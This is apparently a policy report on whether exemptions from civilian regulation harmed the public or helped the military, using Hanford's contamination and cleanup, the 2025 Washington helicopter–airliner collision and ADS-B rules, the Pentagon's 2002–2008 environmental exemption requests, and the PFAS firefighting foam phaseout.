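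A 2018 Washington law required officials to presume that work at Hanford had caused certain cancers and respiratory illnesses. The Supreme Court struck it down in *United States v. Washington* (2022) because it singled out the federal government for higher costs, but the state had already replaced it with a broader law. Giordano and Block found that the Department of Energy has filed more than 500 appeals against state benefits and spent nearly $12 million on outside lawyers and expert testimony. Workers have filed 102 new claims since 2023, and the department has not recommended approving any. It denies responsibility for the illnesses, but the presumption is unlikely to have been wrong in all 102 cases.

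### The downwinders' lawsuits

Thousands of people who had lived downwind began suing Hanford's former contractors, including DuPont and General Electric, in the early 1990s. The companies argued that they had only done what the government told them to. A federal appeals court rejected that defense and held them strictly liable, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove that the companies had been careless.

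The plaintiffs did have to prove that they would not have become ill without Hanford's radiation, which was much harder. In 2005 a jury heard six test cases and awarded two people with thyroid cancer a total of about $545,000. The litigation ended in 2015, mostly in settlements. As at Rocky Flats, taxpayers paid. The cases show that a plant exempt from licensing can still be liable for damages, but the damages came 60 years too late to affect its operation.

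### The Tri-Party Agreement

In May 1989 the Department of Energy, the EPA and the Washington State Department of Ecology signed the Tri-Party Agreement, which sets legally binding deadlines for the cleanup. The 1984 ruling on hazardous waste at Oak Ridge gave the state a strong position.

The agreement originally called for the department to start vitrification, or sealing waste in glass, in 1999, but the department had no working plant by then. Construction of the present plant began in 2002, and Washington sued over the delays in 2008. A court decree then required the plant to start in 2019, and a later amendment extended the deadline for the less radioactive waste to 2023. The department started treating that waste in October 2025, 26 years after the first deadline.

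The department is due to begin treating the most radioactive waste in 2033, under an agreement that the three parties completed in 2025 after nearly four years of negotiation. It will turn the less radioactive waste from 22 tanks into grout, a material like concrete, and ship it out of the state. It will also bypass the plant's largest building, which it has never finished. By August 2026 crews had removed the waste from 24 tanks, according to Seattle DJC's *Hanford completes 24th tank waste retrieval* (2026).

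A state can enforce a cleanup deadline but cannot make Congress fund the work. Tri-Cities Business News reported that Washington State officials calculated the cleanup needed $6.15 billion in the 2026 budget year to meet its deadlines. Cary's *Up to $590 billion still needed to clean up Hanford Site* put actual funding at about $3 billion a year. When the Energy Department expects to miss a deadline, the agencies usually negotiate a new one, and the state can go to court if they can't agree. Some of the delay came from engineering problems that full funding would not have solved.

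### The remaining cost

The Department of Energy estimated in 2025 that finishing the cleanup would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion, on top of the $65 billion it had already spent. It expects to complete most of the work in 2086 and to monitor the site until 2100. Cary reported that the previous range, from 2022, was $300 billion to $640 billion. The low end rose partly because the department added the final disposal of eight reactors, and the high end fell because of the new plan for the tanks.

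These totals include inflation up to 2100, so they look larger than they would in today's dollars. In the high estimate, annual spending peaks at $13 billion in 2075. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, that is worth about $3.8 billion today, not far above the current budget. Hanford is still the most expensive part of the weapons cleanup. GAO's *Does Nuclear Waste Cleanup Really have a 'Not in My Backyard' Problem?*, published in November 2026, puts the cost for all 15 remaining sites at $641 billion to $840 billion.

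Regulation accounts for part of the cost. GAO's *Nuclear Waste*, an October 2026 review, found that disputes over who regulates mixed waste had delayed cleanups. Experts told GAO that some states were in effect regulating radioactivity, which is the department's job, and had added billions of dollars to cleanup costs. At Hanford, grouting more of the less radioactive waste could save up to $210 billion, according to another GAO report.

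The state had reason to be cautious, because an earlier study concluded that grout buried at Hanford would eventually break down as water passed through the soil. Sending the grout to a dry site elsewhere largely avoids that problem. If GAO is right about the savings, a large share of the future cost comes from treatment choices that officials can still change.

### How much of this did exemption cause?

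The dates in the table of releases suggest that exemptions from environmental law caused little of the original contamination. Most of the iodine had escaped by 1947, operators stopped draining tank waste into the ground in 1958, and the river releases peaked by 1965. Congress did not pass the modern Clean Air Act until 1970 or the hazardous-waste law until 1976, so Hanford could not have been exempt from either law in those years.

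Wartime haste explains the plants' design and much of the early iodine release. The Army skipped the usual pilot plant and started reprocessing less than two years after the first controlled chain reaction. Haste is a weaker excuse for draining tank waste into the soil through most of the 1950s, when the operators could have built more tanks.

Ignorance only partly explains the contamination. Officials chose a remote site partly because they feared a large release of radiation. In 1946 a Hanford scientist measured radioactivity in the thyroids of sheep near the plant and reported that the work had "avoided the excitement of public curiosity". So the operators knew that iodine was reaching farm animals while they were still releasing it, and they kept this from the farmers. They understood less about how quickly waste would move through the soil.

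Self-regulation is therefore a more plausible cause of the releases than any waiver. An external regulator with access to the sheep data might have insisted on filters or longer cooling. But it is doubtful that any regulator of the 1940s would have stopped bomb production for that reason.

### The licensed plant at West Valley

A commercial plant at West Valley, New York, gives some idea of what licensing might have changed. Nuclear Fuel Services ran it from 1966 to 1972 under a license from the Atomic Energy Commission. It is the only commercial reprocessing plant to have operated in the United States, and it also left an expensive cleanup. ExchangeMonitor's *Final Cost of West Valley Cleanup Could Hit $10B, GAO Says* (2021) gives the costs in the table, and the figures per ton are those costs divided by tonnage.

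| | Hanford | West Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a license | No | Yes |
| Fuel reprocessed | 96,900 metric tons | 640 metric tons |
| High-level liquid waste generated | 525 million gallons | 600,000 gallons |
| Waste per ton of fuel | About 5,400 gallons | About 940 gallons |
| Spent on cleanup | $65 billion by 2025 | $3.1 billion by February 2020 |
| Estimated remaining cost | $364–589 billion | $1.4–10.6 billion |
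| Total cleanup cost per ton of fuel | $4.4–6.7 million | $7–21 million |

West Valley made much less waste per ton, but this seems to be because its technology was newer. Hanford's last plant, PUREX, had no license and produced about 260 to 1,300 gallons per ton, a range that includes West Valley's figure.

The licensed plant's cleanup costs more per ton of fuel than Hanford's, which is evidence against the idea that a license would have prevented a costly cleanup. It does not show that licensing made matters worse, because a small site has to spread its fixed costs over less fuel, and the Hanford totals include much more future inflation.

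West Valley is an imperfect control because the commission that licensed it also promoted the nuclear industry, and more than half of the fuel it processed came from a government reactor at Hanford. GAO's *Issues Related to the Closing of the Nuclear Fuel Services* (1977) also pointed out that the company could hand the waste over to New York State. That gave the company much the same reason to put off spending as the people running a weapons plant have.

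The clearest difference came after both plants stopped work in 1972. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required safety improvements before West Valley could reopen, and the company decided in 1976 that they were too expensive, according to GAO's *Status of Efforts To Clean Up the Shut-Down Western New York Nuclear* (1980). PUREX needed no license, and the Department of Energy restarted it in 1983 and ran it until 1990. Demand also differed, since the government wanted plutonium for new warheads while the commercial market for reprocessing was weak, but only West Valley had to meet an external regulator's safety requirements before it could produce more waste.

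Self-regulation also delayed the cleanup. The department did not accept until 1987 that hazardous-waste law covered all its mixed waste, and by then every single-shell tank at Hanford was past its 20-year design life.

### Would early treatment have been cheaper?

No early estimate for treating all of Hanford's tank waste is readily available, but a rough one can be based on West Valley's. GAO's *Nuclear Issues at Western New York Nuclear Service Center* gives an estimate from about 1980 of $180 million to solidify the liquid waste there, dismantle the plant and look after the burial areas. That is $300 for each gallon of liquid waste, or about $940 in 2020 prices. At $940 a gallon, cleaning up Hanford's 54 million gallons would have cost about $51 billion. The government has already spent more than that on the whole Hanford site, and almost all the tank waste is still untreated.

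The 1980 estimate was far too low for West Valley itself. The government finished turning the liquid waste there into glass in 2002, and by 2020 it had spent $3.1 billion on the site, more than five times the estimate after adjusting for inflation. That is about $5,200 a gallon, and at this rate Hanford's tank waste would cost about $280 billion. Prompt treatment might still have saved money by preventing leaks and avoiding decades of guarding and maintaining old tanks, work that takes up a large part of each year's budget. But most of the gap between $51 billion and today's estimates could be due to people in 1980 underestimating the job.

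## Military aircraft and the rules of civil aviation

Investigators can reconstruct an air crash almost second by second, so its causes are easier to establish than those of Hanford's contamination. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, which a national-security exemption allowed. But investigators concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the collision.

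### Public aircraft

US law divides aircraft into "public" and "civil". Aircraft that the armed forces own and fly on military business are public. A chartered airliner carrying troops is normally civil, but it becomes public if the Secretary of Defense designates the flight as required in the national interest.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only civil aircraft. A manufacturer must first show through analysis and flight tests that a design meets the FAA's standards. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the FAA can order repairs to the whole fleet if a defect appears later. Public aircraft, which include military aircraft, are exempt from these requirements. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the main international treaty on civil aviation, also excludes military aircraft. It requires governments only to have "due regard" for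 the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their military aircraft.

The armed services certify their aircraft themselves. Engineers in each service check a design against a Defense Department handbook of criteria, which they adapt to the aircraft's mission. If the design falls short, a senior official can accept the remaining risk and let the aircraft fly. The services also use civilian certification where it suits them. Boeing based the Air Force's KC-46 tanker on its 767 airliner, for example, and obtained FAA certificates for the tanker before the Air Force completed its own approval.

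The military has practical reasons for a separate system, since the FAA has no standards for ejection seats or for dropping bombs. But military and civil aircraft share the sky, so many of the FAA's rules on right of way and use of airspace cover all aircraft. A military commander can authorize deviations from these rules in an emergency or for "urgent military necessity", but must notify the FAA.

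### Noise and engine emissions

The FAA applies its noise limits when it certifies a civil design, so a fighter without a civil certificate doesn't have to meet them. Since 1973 the FAA has also barred civil aircraft, but not military jets, from flying faster than sound over land without special permission. In June 2025 the president ordered the agency to repeal that ban. The military services study the noise around their bases and advise local governments on where to allow housing, but no civilian agency limits how loud a combat aircraft can be.

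The EPA limits smoke, nitrogen oxides and other pollutants from aircraft engines, and the FAA enforces those limits. The regulations define an aircraft as an airplane with a standard civil airworthiness certificate, which military aircraft generally lack, so the limits generally don't apply to them. The Clean Air Act also forbids states to set aircraft-engine standards that differ from the federal ones. The president therefore doesn't need the act's waiver for "uniquely military" equipment to keep a high-emission fighter in service.

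Both are scope exclusions. The position-broadcast rule, however, does apply to military aircraft, so the services needed an exemption from it.

### ADS-B Out and "sensitive" flights

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast, or ADS-B, has two parts. With ADS-B Out, an aircraft transmits its GPS position, altitude and speed at least once a second. With ADS-B In, it receives these transmissions from other aircraft and can display them to the pilots. The FAA has never required ADS-B In, but since January 2020 it has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace, including around the busiest airports.

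The broadcast is unencrypted, so hobbyists can pick it up with cheap receivers, and websites publish the tracks. In 2019 the FAA changed its rule so it could authorize an aircraft on a "sensitive government mission" to stop transmitting if the broadcast would compromise the mission's security or endanger people. In *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates accidents, describes a 2024 agreement between the FAA and the Defense Department. The agreement said that the Secretary of Transportation could not require ADS-B equipment on "special mission" aircraft. The Defense Department was to keep its own list of aircraft types that would go without ADS-B Out for security reasons or because they were about to be retired.

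The Army aviation brigade responsible for the helicopter read "sensitive" broadly. Its procedures counted training flights to mission sites and flights along mission routes as sensitive. Crews on these flights had to use older transponder modes, which answer radar signals but do not broadcast a GPS position, and were not to change modes in the air. The FAA had written an exemption for sensitive missions, and the brigade in effect decided which of its flights qualified.

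### The collision

The helicopter, a UH-60L Black Hawk, was on its pilot's annual evaluation flight with night-vision goggles. It flew south along the Potomac River on Route 4, a charted helicopter route through Washington with a maximum altitude of 200 feet near the airport. American Airlines flight 5342 was arriving from Wichita, Kansas, with 64 people aboard. The tower controller asked its pilots to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which took the jet across the helicopter's path.

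Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gives the NTSB's analysis of the last two minutes before the collision. The controller told the helicopter crew about a jet "circling" to runway 33, but poor radio reception cut out that word. The instructor pilot reported the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which means keeping clear of it by eye. The instructor was probably looking at one of several other planes approaching runway 1, since only 5% to 7% of arrivals from the south had used runway 33 in the previous year.

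About 17 seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the key words of the instruction. The jet's collision-avoidance system had already called out "Traffic, traffic", but it was designed not to give climb or descend instructions so close to the ground. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before the collision, which happened at 278 feet.

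### What part did the exemption play?

The exemption meant the helicopter did not have to broadcast. About eight minutes before the collision, its transponder switched to the mode that should have turned ADS-B Out on. The NTSB thinks the crew probably made this change, against the brigade's procedures, to make themselves visible in busy airspace. The helicopter still did not broadcast because the transponder had the wrong settings, probably since the Army installed it in April 2023.

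The NTSB found that the missing broadcast made no difference that night. Radar was tracking the helicopter, so the controller could see it, and a broadcast would not have appreciably changed the timing of the tower's conflict alert. The jet had no ADS-B In, so it could not have received the signal. The table compares the exemption with the other factors.

| Factor | What the NTSB found | Role of military exemption or self-regulation |
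|---|---|---|
| Route design | A helicopter at 200 feet along the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a plane landing on runway 33 | None. The FAA approved the route for civil and military helicopters |
| Altitude error | The altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so the crew thought they were below the limit | Some. Civil altimeters have similar tolerances, but the Army's manual omitted an extra error caused by external fuel-tank mounts |
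| Controller workload | One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, 12 aircraft in all, though staff were available to split the job | None |
| Visual separation | The crew reported seeing the jet without positively identifying it | Some. The Army had no documented training on the airport's airplane traffic |
| Warning equipment | Neither aircraft had an integrated ADS-B In display | None. The FAA did not require one on any aircraft |
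| No ADS-B Out | Did not contribute | The exemption allowed it, but faulty settings would have prevented the broadcast anyway |

The first two rows show that, even with a correct altimeter, the crew could have obeyed the altitude limit and still passed dangerously close to the jet. A civil helicopter on the same route would have had the same narrow clearance and the same overloaded controller.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA. As an external regulator, the agency was supposed to catch hazards, but it created the largest one by putting the route too close to the runway's approach path, and it failed to review the route regularly. FAA rules called for a yearly review of helicopter charts, but the agency could produce no record of one for Washington. It had also rejected earlier NTSB recommendations on ADS-B In, and said in November 2024 that its existing requirements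 were adequate. The Army's failure to tell pilots about altimeter error was another cause, and its incomplete safety management system was a contributing factor.

ADS-B In might have prevented the collision. In an NTSB simulation, such a system would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds and again 35 seconds before impact, compared with the 19 seconds they had. Ground stations can relay the positions of aircraft that radar is tracking, so the jet could have received the helicopter's position even if the helicopter was not broadcasting it. The helicopter's pilots had tablets that could have alerted them 48 seconds before impact, but Army crews rarely looked at them when flying low, and their helmets could not play the audio alert. NTSB chair Homendy has said that ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented the crash, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*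 (2026). In its written findings, the NTSB more cautiously states that better information "could have enabled" the jet's crew to act earlier.

The exemption still weakens a civilian safety system, because ADS-B In works best when every aircraft broadcasts. The exemption may also have helped hide the transponder fault. The FAA had no ADS-B data from this helicopter for the two years before the crash, and nobody seems to have noticed. If the Army had expected the helicopter to broadcast on ordinary training flights, someone would have been more likely to ask why it never did. The Army later found wrong settings on several other helicopters in the same battalion.

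### Why accident rates are hard to compare

The NTSB could establish how this collision happened because it had flight recorders, radar data and witnesses, and could simulate the flight with different equipment. One investigation can't show how often military exemptions cause accidents. Comparing military and civil accident rates might, but the two usually measure different things.

The military services classify accidents, which they call mishaps, mainly by injury and repair cost. Their most serious class includes any mishap with a death, a destroyed aircraft or damage above a set dollar amount. The NTSB classifies a civil event as an accident if someone dies or is seriously hurt, or if the aircraft is substantially damaged, whatever the cost. A bird strike that wrecks a fighter's engine could therefore fall in the military's most serious class because of the repair cost alone, while a hard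 landing that substantially damages a civilian trainer counts as an accident even if the repair is inexpensive.

Military and civil aircraft also do different kinds of flying. Airliners spend most of their time cruising between airports, while Army helicopters often fly low at night, with crews using night-vision goggles. Even comparing only fatal accidents per flight hour would not separate the effect of the rules from the danger of the missions. A fair test would compare military and civil aircraft doing the same kind of flying in the same place, but few published figures make that comparison.

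Washington's helicopter routes come close to meeting that condition. The NTSB examined 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 and found that 260 exceeded the altitude limit at some point. About 79% of the helicopter tracks in the data were military, but the NTSB could not say what share of the violations was. It also counted 4,067 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when a helicopter on Route 1 or Route 4 came within 1,000 feet of an airplane, including 348 within 500 feet. Those figures show that the airspace was dangerous long before the crash, but not whether helicopters with ADS-B Out turned off had more close calls than the rest.

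### What the FAA and the Army changed

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately and in March 2025 removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. It also barred planes from runway 33 during certain helicopter operations. That month its acting head told a Senate committee that the agency would require aircraft near the airport to broadcast ADS-B Out, with few exceptions. This requirement narrowed the exemption near that airport but did not change the national rule.

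The Army ordered a one-time check of its transponders and told Black Hawk pilots with external fuel-tank mounts to stay 50 feet below any maximum altitude. When the NTSB finished its report in January 2026, the Army still had no routine for repeating the transponder check. The NTSB asked the Defense Department to let crews turn on ADS-B Out in flight and to install ADS-B In on all military aircraft that fly where civil aircraft must broadcast. Forty-seven of the NTSB's 50 recommendations to various bodies were still open in December 2026, according to *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026).

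In the annual defense act of December 2025, Congress restricted military helicopter training near Washington unless the helicopter gave airliners a compatible proximity warning. The head of a military service could waive this requirement if the Transportation Secretary agreed. The helicopter in the collision would apparently have met the standard, since the jet's system detected it and alerted the crew. The same month, the Senate unanimously passed a stricter bill, the ROTOR Act.

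### The Pentagon's objections

In February 2026 the Pentagon said the ROTOR Act would create unresolved budget burdens and risks to operational security. The bill then failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed in the House, which passed its own version, the ALERT Act, in April. Negotiators settled the military terms last. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reported on November 17 that they had agreed on terms for civilian aircraft but not for military aircraft.

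The security objection is reasonable for some flights. Helicopters around Washington carry senior officials and rehearse emergency missions, and an adversary who collected months of public tracks could learn their routes and landing sites. Training flights can reveal as much as real ones if they follow the same paths. Broadcasting resembles a capability penalty for such flights, because a mission that depends on concealment works less well when anyone can track the aircraft.

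But even with the exemption, the Black Hawk's track appeared in public databases after it changed transponder modes, because receivers on the ground can locate an aircraft by comparing when its signals reach them. Crews could also have kept their position broadcast off at a sensitive site and turned it on near the airport. The brigade's commander defended the ban on changing modes by saying that switching kept pilots looking down for too long, but the operator's manual and a former instructor pilot indicated that it took two button pushes.

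Cost is a separate objection. A receiver does not reveal an aircraft's position, but the services would have to fit receivers to a large and varied fleet. Daleo reports that the final agreement lets some aircraft use portable devices, which should reduce the cost.

### The December 2026 agreement

Congressional leaders announced a combined bill on December 7, 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), a release from the committee's Democrats, says the bill "eliminates" the military exemption, but its detailed summary describes a narrower exemption. Routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, reports that special mission aircraft would keep an exception.

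The Black Hawk's evaluation flight would not have qualified under these terms. The FAA would have a year to revise its regulations and its agreements with the services, and would then have to review the exceptions every year. The bill also requires GAO to compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change, which could provide the kind of count missing for most aviation exemptions.

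By the end of 2031, aircraft that must broadcast would also need ADS-B In. The requirement would cover most military aircraft as well as civil ones, but exclude some special and experimental types. The civilian rule would therefore become stricter while the military exemption narrowed.

None of this was law when IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026) appeared on December 8. Congressional leaders expected to attach the bill to a year-end package, possibly one to fund the government. Until it passes, the national exemption for sensitive government missions remains in force. If it passes, its effect will depend largely on which aircraft count as "special mission" and who keeps the list. Under the 2024 agreement, the Defense Department decided which aircraft types would go without ADS-B Out.

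## Whether civilian rules weaken the military

The Pentagon opposed the ROTOR Act by predicting harm to security and budgets. In its longest campaign against environmental rules, it also predicted that the rules would stop troops from training as they expect to fight. Congress had auditors check that claim. The auditors found canceled exercises and unrealistic training at some bases, but the military's own records did not show that environmental law had reduced readiness.

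### The campaign of 2002 to 2008

In April 2002 the Defense Department sent Congress eight proposals called the Readiness and Range Preservation Initiative. Congress soon passed the two that concerned land transfers for conservation. The other six would each have changed an environmental law.

| Law | What the department wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Migratory Bird Treaty Act | Permission to kill birds accidentally during readiness activities | Granted in 2002, with conditions |
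| Endangered Species Act | Base conservation plans in place of "critical habitat" on military land | Granted in 2003, with conditions |
| Marine Mammal Protection Act | An exemption power for the Secretary of Defense and a narrower definition of "harassment" | Granted in 2003 |
| Clean Air Act | Up to three years to fit emissions from readiness activities into state clean-air plans | Refused |
| RCRA | Munitions on an active range would not count as waste | Refused |
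| Superfund | Munitions on an active range would not count as a "release" of hazardous substances | Refused |

The department kept asking for the last three through its proposals for the 2008 budget year, then dropped them.

The department made the request about birds after a federal judge ruled in 2002 that the military needed permits for accidentally killing them, which threatened the Navy's live-fire practice on Farallon de Medinilla, a small Pacific island. The waste and Superfund requests were precautions against lawsuits, which had not yet stopped any training. EPA's 1997 munitions rule already kept shells lying on a range outside RCRA's waste rules, but a court can strike down a regulation, so the department wanted the same principle in a statute. It feared that a judge might otherwise close a range until the military had cleared it.

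Opponents replied that munitions can pollute groundwater while a range is still in use. The Congressional Research Service noted that the new definitions could take away states' power to check whether contamination was leaving a range. The definitions could also block citizen suits, in which private parties enforce an environmental law. EPA, though part of the same administration, shared part of this concern. It told the White House budget office that state regulators might have to wait for harm to appear outside a range before acting, which could make the response slower and more expensive.

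The clean-air proposal would also have required EPA to approve a state's plan, making the state legally compliant, even if military emissions left an area's residents breathing air that didn't meet the standards.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the existing waivers were enough. The department said that applying case by case was too burdensome for the number of exercises it ran, and that one- and two-year limits did not suit ongoing training. But it had seldom applied, and GAO's *Military Training* (2008) found that it had received every case-by-case exemption it had asked for. It had never used the waivers in the Clean Air Act or Superfund, or used the RCRA waiver to cover training.

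Congress mostly granted exemptions that would harm wildlife and refused those that might endanger people. The Congressional Research Service reported stronger opposition to the air, waste and Superfund proposals because of the risks to human health.

### What the 2002 audit could measure

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the readiness claim just as the campaign began. For *Military Training* (2002), its auditors visited four bases and two major commands and asked what training had been lost. They then looked for the effects in military units' monthly reports. A unit below the highest level of readiness must choose the reasons from a list that includes inadequate training areas.

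Every place the auditors visited had lost some training. At Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base in California, rules protecting endangered species limited off-road driving and digging. Yet very few active-duty units blamed training areas for a failure to reach combat-ready status in the 2001 budget year. The department's quarterly readiness reports to Congress from April 1999 to December 2001 mentioned the problem only twice.

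The Marine Corps had the best data. It listed the tasks that two types of unit and two military specialties had to practice, and checked how many they could perform to standard at Camp Pendleton. In a continuous exercise, such as a landing followed by an advance inland, they could perform 60% to 69% of the tasks to standard. When Marines could practice each task separately anywhere on the base, this rose to 75% to 92%. Training was clearly restricted, but the study did not show how much of the loss came from environmental law. Terrain, recreation areas and poor access also kept Marines off the beaches.

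Many of the department's other complaints had little to do with pollution or wildlife, so an exemption from environmental law would not have solved them. Towns were growing around its bases, airlines wanted more airspace, and phone companies wanted its radio frequencies. The Army also found that only 22% of its active-duty bases in the United States had enough land for their light maneuver training.

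The best example of a rule stopping training comes from the Massachusetts Military Reservation, where munitions residues were leaching into drinking water. EPA essentially ended live-fire training there in 1997, but it acted under the Safe Drinking Water Act, which the Defense Department's 2002 proposals would not have changed.

GAO recommended that the department list its training needs and the land available to meet them, and improve its readiness reports. The department largely agreed but made slow progress. GAO told Congress in April 2003 that the services still had no comprehensive record of what training around restrictions cost them. GAO's *Military Training* (2004) found that the department's plan for its ranges did not fully meet Congress's requirements. According to Inside Defense, GAO warned that without more work the department's legislative proposals would remain poorly supported.

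### The 2008 audit

The House Armed Services Committee ordered a fuller study while the last three requests were still pending. GAO chose to visit 17 training sites already known to have problems. Harm to readiness was most likely to appear at these sites, so the choice should have favored the department, but it also meant that GAO could not generalize its findings to the whole military.

The auditors again found that environmental rules had limited training. At the Goldwater range in Arizona, 72 of 878 F-16 training exercises, or about 8%, were canceled in 2004 because endangered Sonoran pronghorn were present. At Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, eight naval special warfare exercises were canceled in about three years because of new bald eagle nests. Marines at Camp Pendleton could use only about 6% of the base's 17 miles of beach for major landings, partly because of environmental restrictions.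 They also planted flags to represent foxholes instead of digging them.

Trainers usually found ways around the restrictions. Some told troops to treat a protected area as a minefield or a holy site, because real operations also have places soldiers must avoid. GAO read the readiness reports of active-duty Army, Navy and Marine Corps combat units for 2006 and 2007, including commanders' comments. Units that were poorly trained blamed problems such as shortages of people or equipment, but not environmental restrictions. GAO did not review the Air Force's data, but Air Force officials described the same pattern.

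However, commanders did not have to record environmental restrictions in the reports, and many left them out because they had completed the required tasks by some other means. A Marine who plants a flag instead of digging a foxhole has met the requirement but has not learned how long digging takes under fire. Some Pentagon officials told GAO that units could be reported as ready this way and still be ill-prepared for combat. The audit therefore cannot rule out a loss of training quality that the reports did not record.

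The services were building better measures. The Army developed a tool to calculate how much each restriction reduced training, but officials at several bases complained that it exaggerated the reductions. GAO compared the tool's data with the land actually available at Fort Lewis and Fort Stewart and found discrepancies.

The department's case was weakest for the exemptions it was still requesting. It could not name a time when the Clean Air Act had stopped it from moving troops or equipment to a polluted area. Before the 2005 round of base closures, it had asked the services whether this would be a problem, and they said no. It had no example of a private RCRA lawsuit that had restricted training on an active range. The Army itself had imposed the firing restrictions at Eagle River Flats in Alaska, after a study linked white phosphorus shells to waterfowl deaths. The department had no Superfund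 example either. GAO concluded that it had not made a "sound business case", meaning an argument that sets out the problem, the alternatives, and the expected costs, benefits and risks.

The audit also offered some support for the exemptions Congress had granted. GAO found no case in which the bird or habitat exemption had harmed the environment, though the effects of the Navy's sonar exemption were still uncertain. On San Clemente Island in California, a Navy-supported breeding program had raised the number of endangered loggerhead shrikes from about 18 in 2000 to more than 88 in 2007. But the habitat exemption may not have helped training much. Federal wildlife officials said that it only put their existing practice into law, and that habitat designations would have had little or no effect on how the military used its land.

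### The department's reply

Michael Dominguez, a senior Pentagon personnel official, responded for the department in March 2008. He praised GAO's "balanced approach" and agreed that future requests should include a proper analysis. But he said most past proposals had already included enough supporting information, and that the department had explained the risks to training as far as was feasible.

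Dominguez also objected to the word "exemptions", which he said made the department seem to be avoiding its environmental duties. His objection has some merit for the habitat provision, which replaces one form of protection with another, but is less convincing for the waste proposal, which would have removed munitions on active ranges from the law altogether.

The reply did not supply the missing examples. The department runs hundreds of bases, had pressed for these changes for about six years, and had a strong incentive to find a canceled deployment or a closed range. Its failure to produce one is fairly good evidence that the air, waste and Superfund laws were not seriously harming training, even though the readiness data were poor.

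### Firefighting foam

Restrictions on training land don't make a weapon or a fire truck less effective. The change in firefighting foam comes closer to reducing military capability, because Congress told the military to replace its foam with a product that performs worse in some ways.

The military adopted aqueous film-forming foam (AFFF) after a fire on the aircraft carrier *Forrestal* killed 134 people in 1967. Like other firefighting foams, AFFF covers burning fuel with a blanket that holds in the flammable vapor, but its blanket lasts longer and its fluorine compounds also spread a thin film over the fuel. Those compounds are PFAS, or "forever chemicals", some of which may cause cancer, damage the liver and harm fetal development. Foam from training, accidents and real fires got into the water on and around bases. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself,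 reported that 588 installations needed detailed investigation for PFAS.

In December 2019 Congress required the military to stop buying the foam for use on land by October 2023 and to stop using it at its bases after October 1, 2024. No replacement met the military's performance standard at the time, so Congress also ordered the Navy to write a standard for fluorine-free foam.

In 2022 the Pentagon told the Navy that the main test for the new foam should be putting out a jet fuel fire, with a gasoline fire as a secondary test. The foam also had to flow much like AFFF so that existing equipment could spray it. The older AFFF standard used gasoline, which gives off flammable vapor more readily than jet fuel. Putting jet fuel first suited airfields, where it is the main danger, and probably made it easier for a fluorine-free foam to qualify.

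The Navy published the standard in January 2023, and the first foam qualified that September. GAO's *Firefighting Foam* (2024) describes how the qualified products differ from AFFF.

| | AFFF | Qualified fluorine-free foam |
|---|---|---|
| How it smothers fuel | Film and a longer-lasting foam blanket | Foam blanket only |
| Amount needed to put out a fire | Less | More |
| Mixing with water in advance | Possible | Not possible |
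| Very hot or cold conditions | Used in equipment that must work in them | Standard does not require it |
| Mixing brands in one system | Possible | Not possible |
| Price of a 55-gallon drum | $1,650 | $1,908 |

Firefighters also have to learn a different technique. In April 2022 the department assumed that the new foam would be a "drop-in" replacement requiring no changes to equipment, but within a year it was planning for minor modifications and some exceptions. By December 2023 the services estimated that the transition would cost about $2.2 billion.

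These drawbacks were manageable for ordinary fire trucks. Crews can carry more foam, learn the new technique and mix the foam with water as they spray. The Army's deployable firefighting equipment was harder to convert, because some of it, such as backpack extinguishers, holds foam already mixed with water. Some must also work in extreme temperatures or where the only water is salty, and the new standard covers neither. The Army therefore planned to convert its buildings and ordinary vehicles but keep AFFF in its tactical equipment while it looked for another product.

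Aircraft hangars needed less protection than the military had given them. The Air Force studied the risk and concluded that water sprinklers, with other precautions, were as safe as foam. The Navy also planned to remove foam from most of its hangars. Dayton Daily News' *Firefighting foam/PFAS use would be extended under new defense bill* reported that by early 2023 the Air Force had shut off foam systems at 1,038 of the 1,095 facilities that had them. Without the ban, the services might have kept assuming that hangars needed foam.

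Congress left ships out of the ban from the start, so the Navy needs no waiver to use AFFF at sea. The new standard covers only land-based use with fresh water, whereas ships normally fight fires with seawater. A crew at sea also cannot retreat and wait for help. The exclusion protects the use for which the Navy first developed its AFFF standard.

### Waivers and a later deadline

Congress allowed the Secretary of Defense two one-year waivers. The conditions were much stricter than the "paramount interest" test in the pollution laws. The Secretary had to certify that the waiver was necessary to protect life and safety, and give Congress 60 days' notice. The department also had to describe its progress, its spending and the alternatives it had considered, and explain which types of equipment needed the waiver and why. This justification was close to the business case that GAO had found missing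 in 2008.

The Department of Defense used both waivers. It briefed Congress on them in June 2024 and May 2025, according to its *PFAS Task Force* page, and the Secretary issued the second on July 31, 2025. Together they moved the deadline to October 1, 2026, which was supposed to be final. Army officials had told GAO's auditors that they could not be sure of finding a foam for their tactical equipment by then. Pentagon officials said that if the Army found none, it would have to stop using that equipment unless Congress made an exception.

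In the defense act of December 2025, Congress instead changed the deadline to October 1, 2026, and allowed extensions to 2027 and 2028. Frazin's *Defense Bill Delays Phaseout Of ‘Forever Chemicals’ In Firefighting Foam* traced the two-year delay to the House version of the bill. A statement from the environmental group EWG, *Congress opens door to more ‘forever chemicals’ contamination at military bases* (2025), warned that more pollution would raise cleanup costs and undermine years of investment in safer alternatives.

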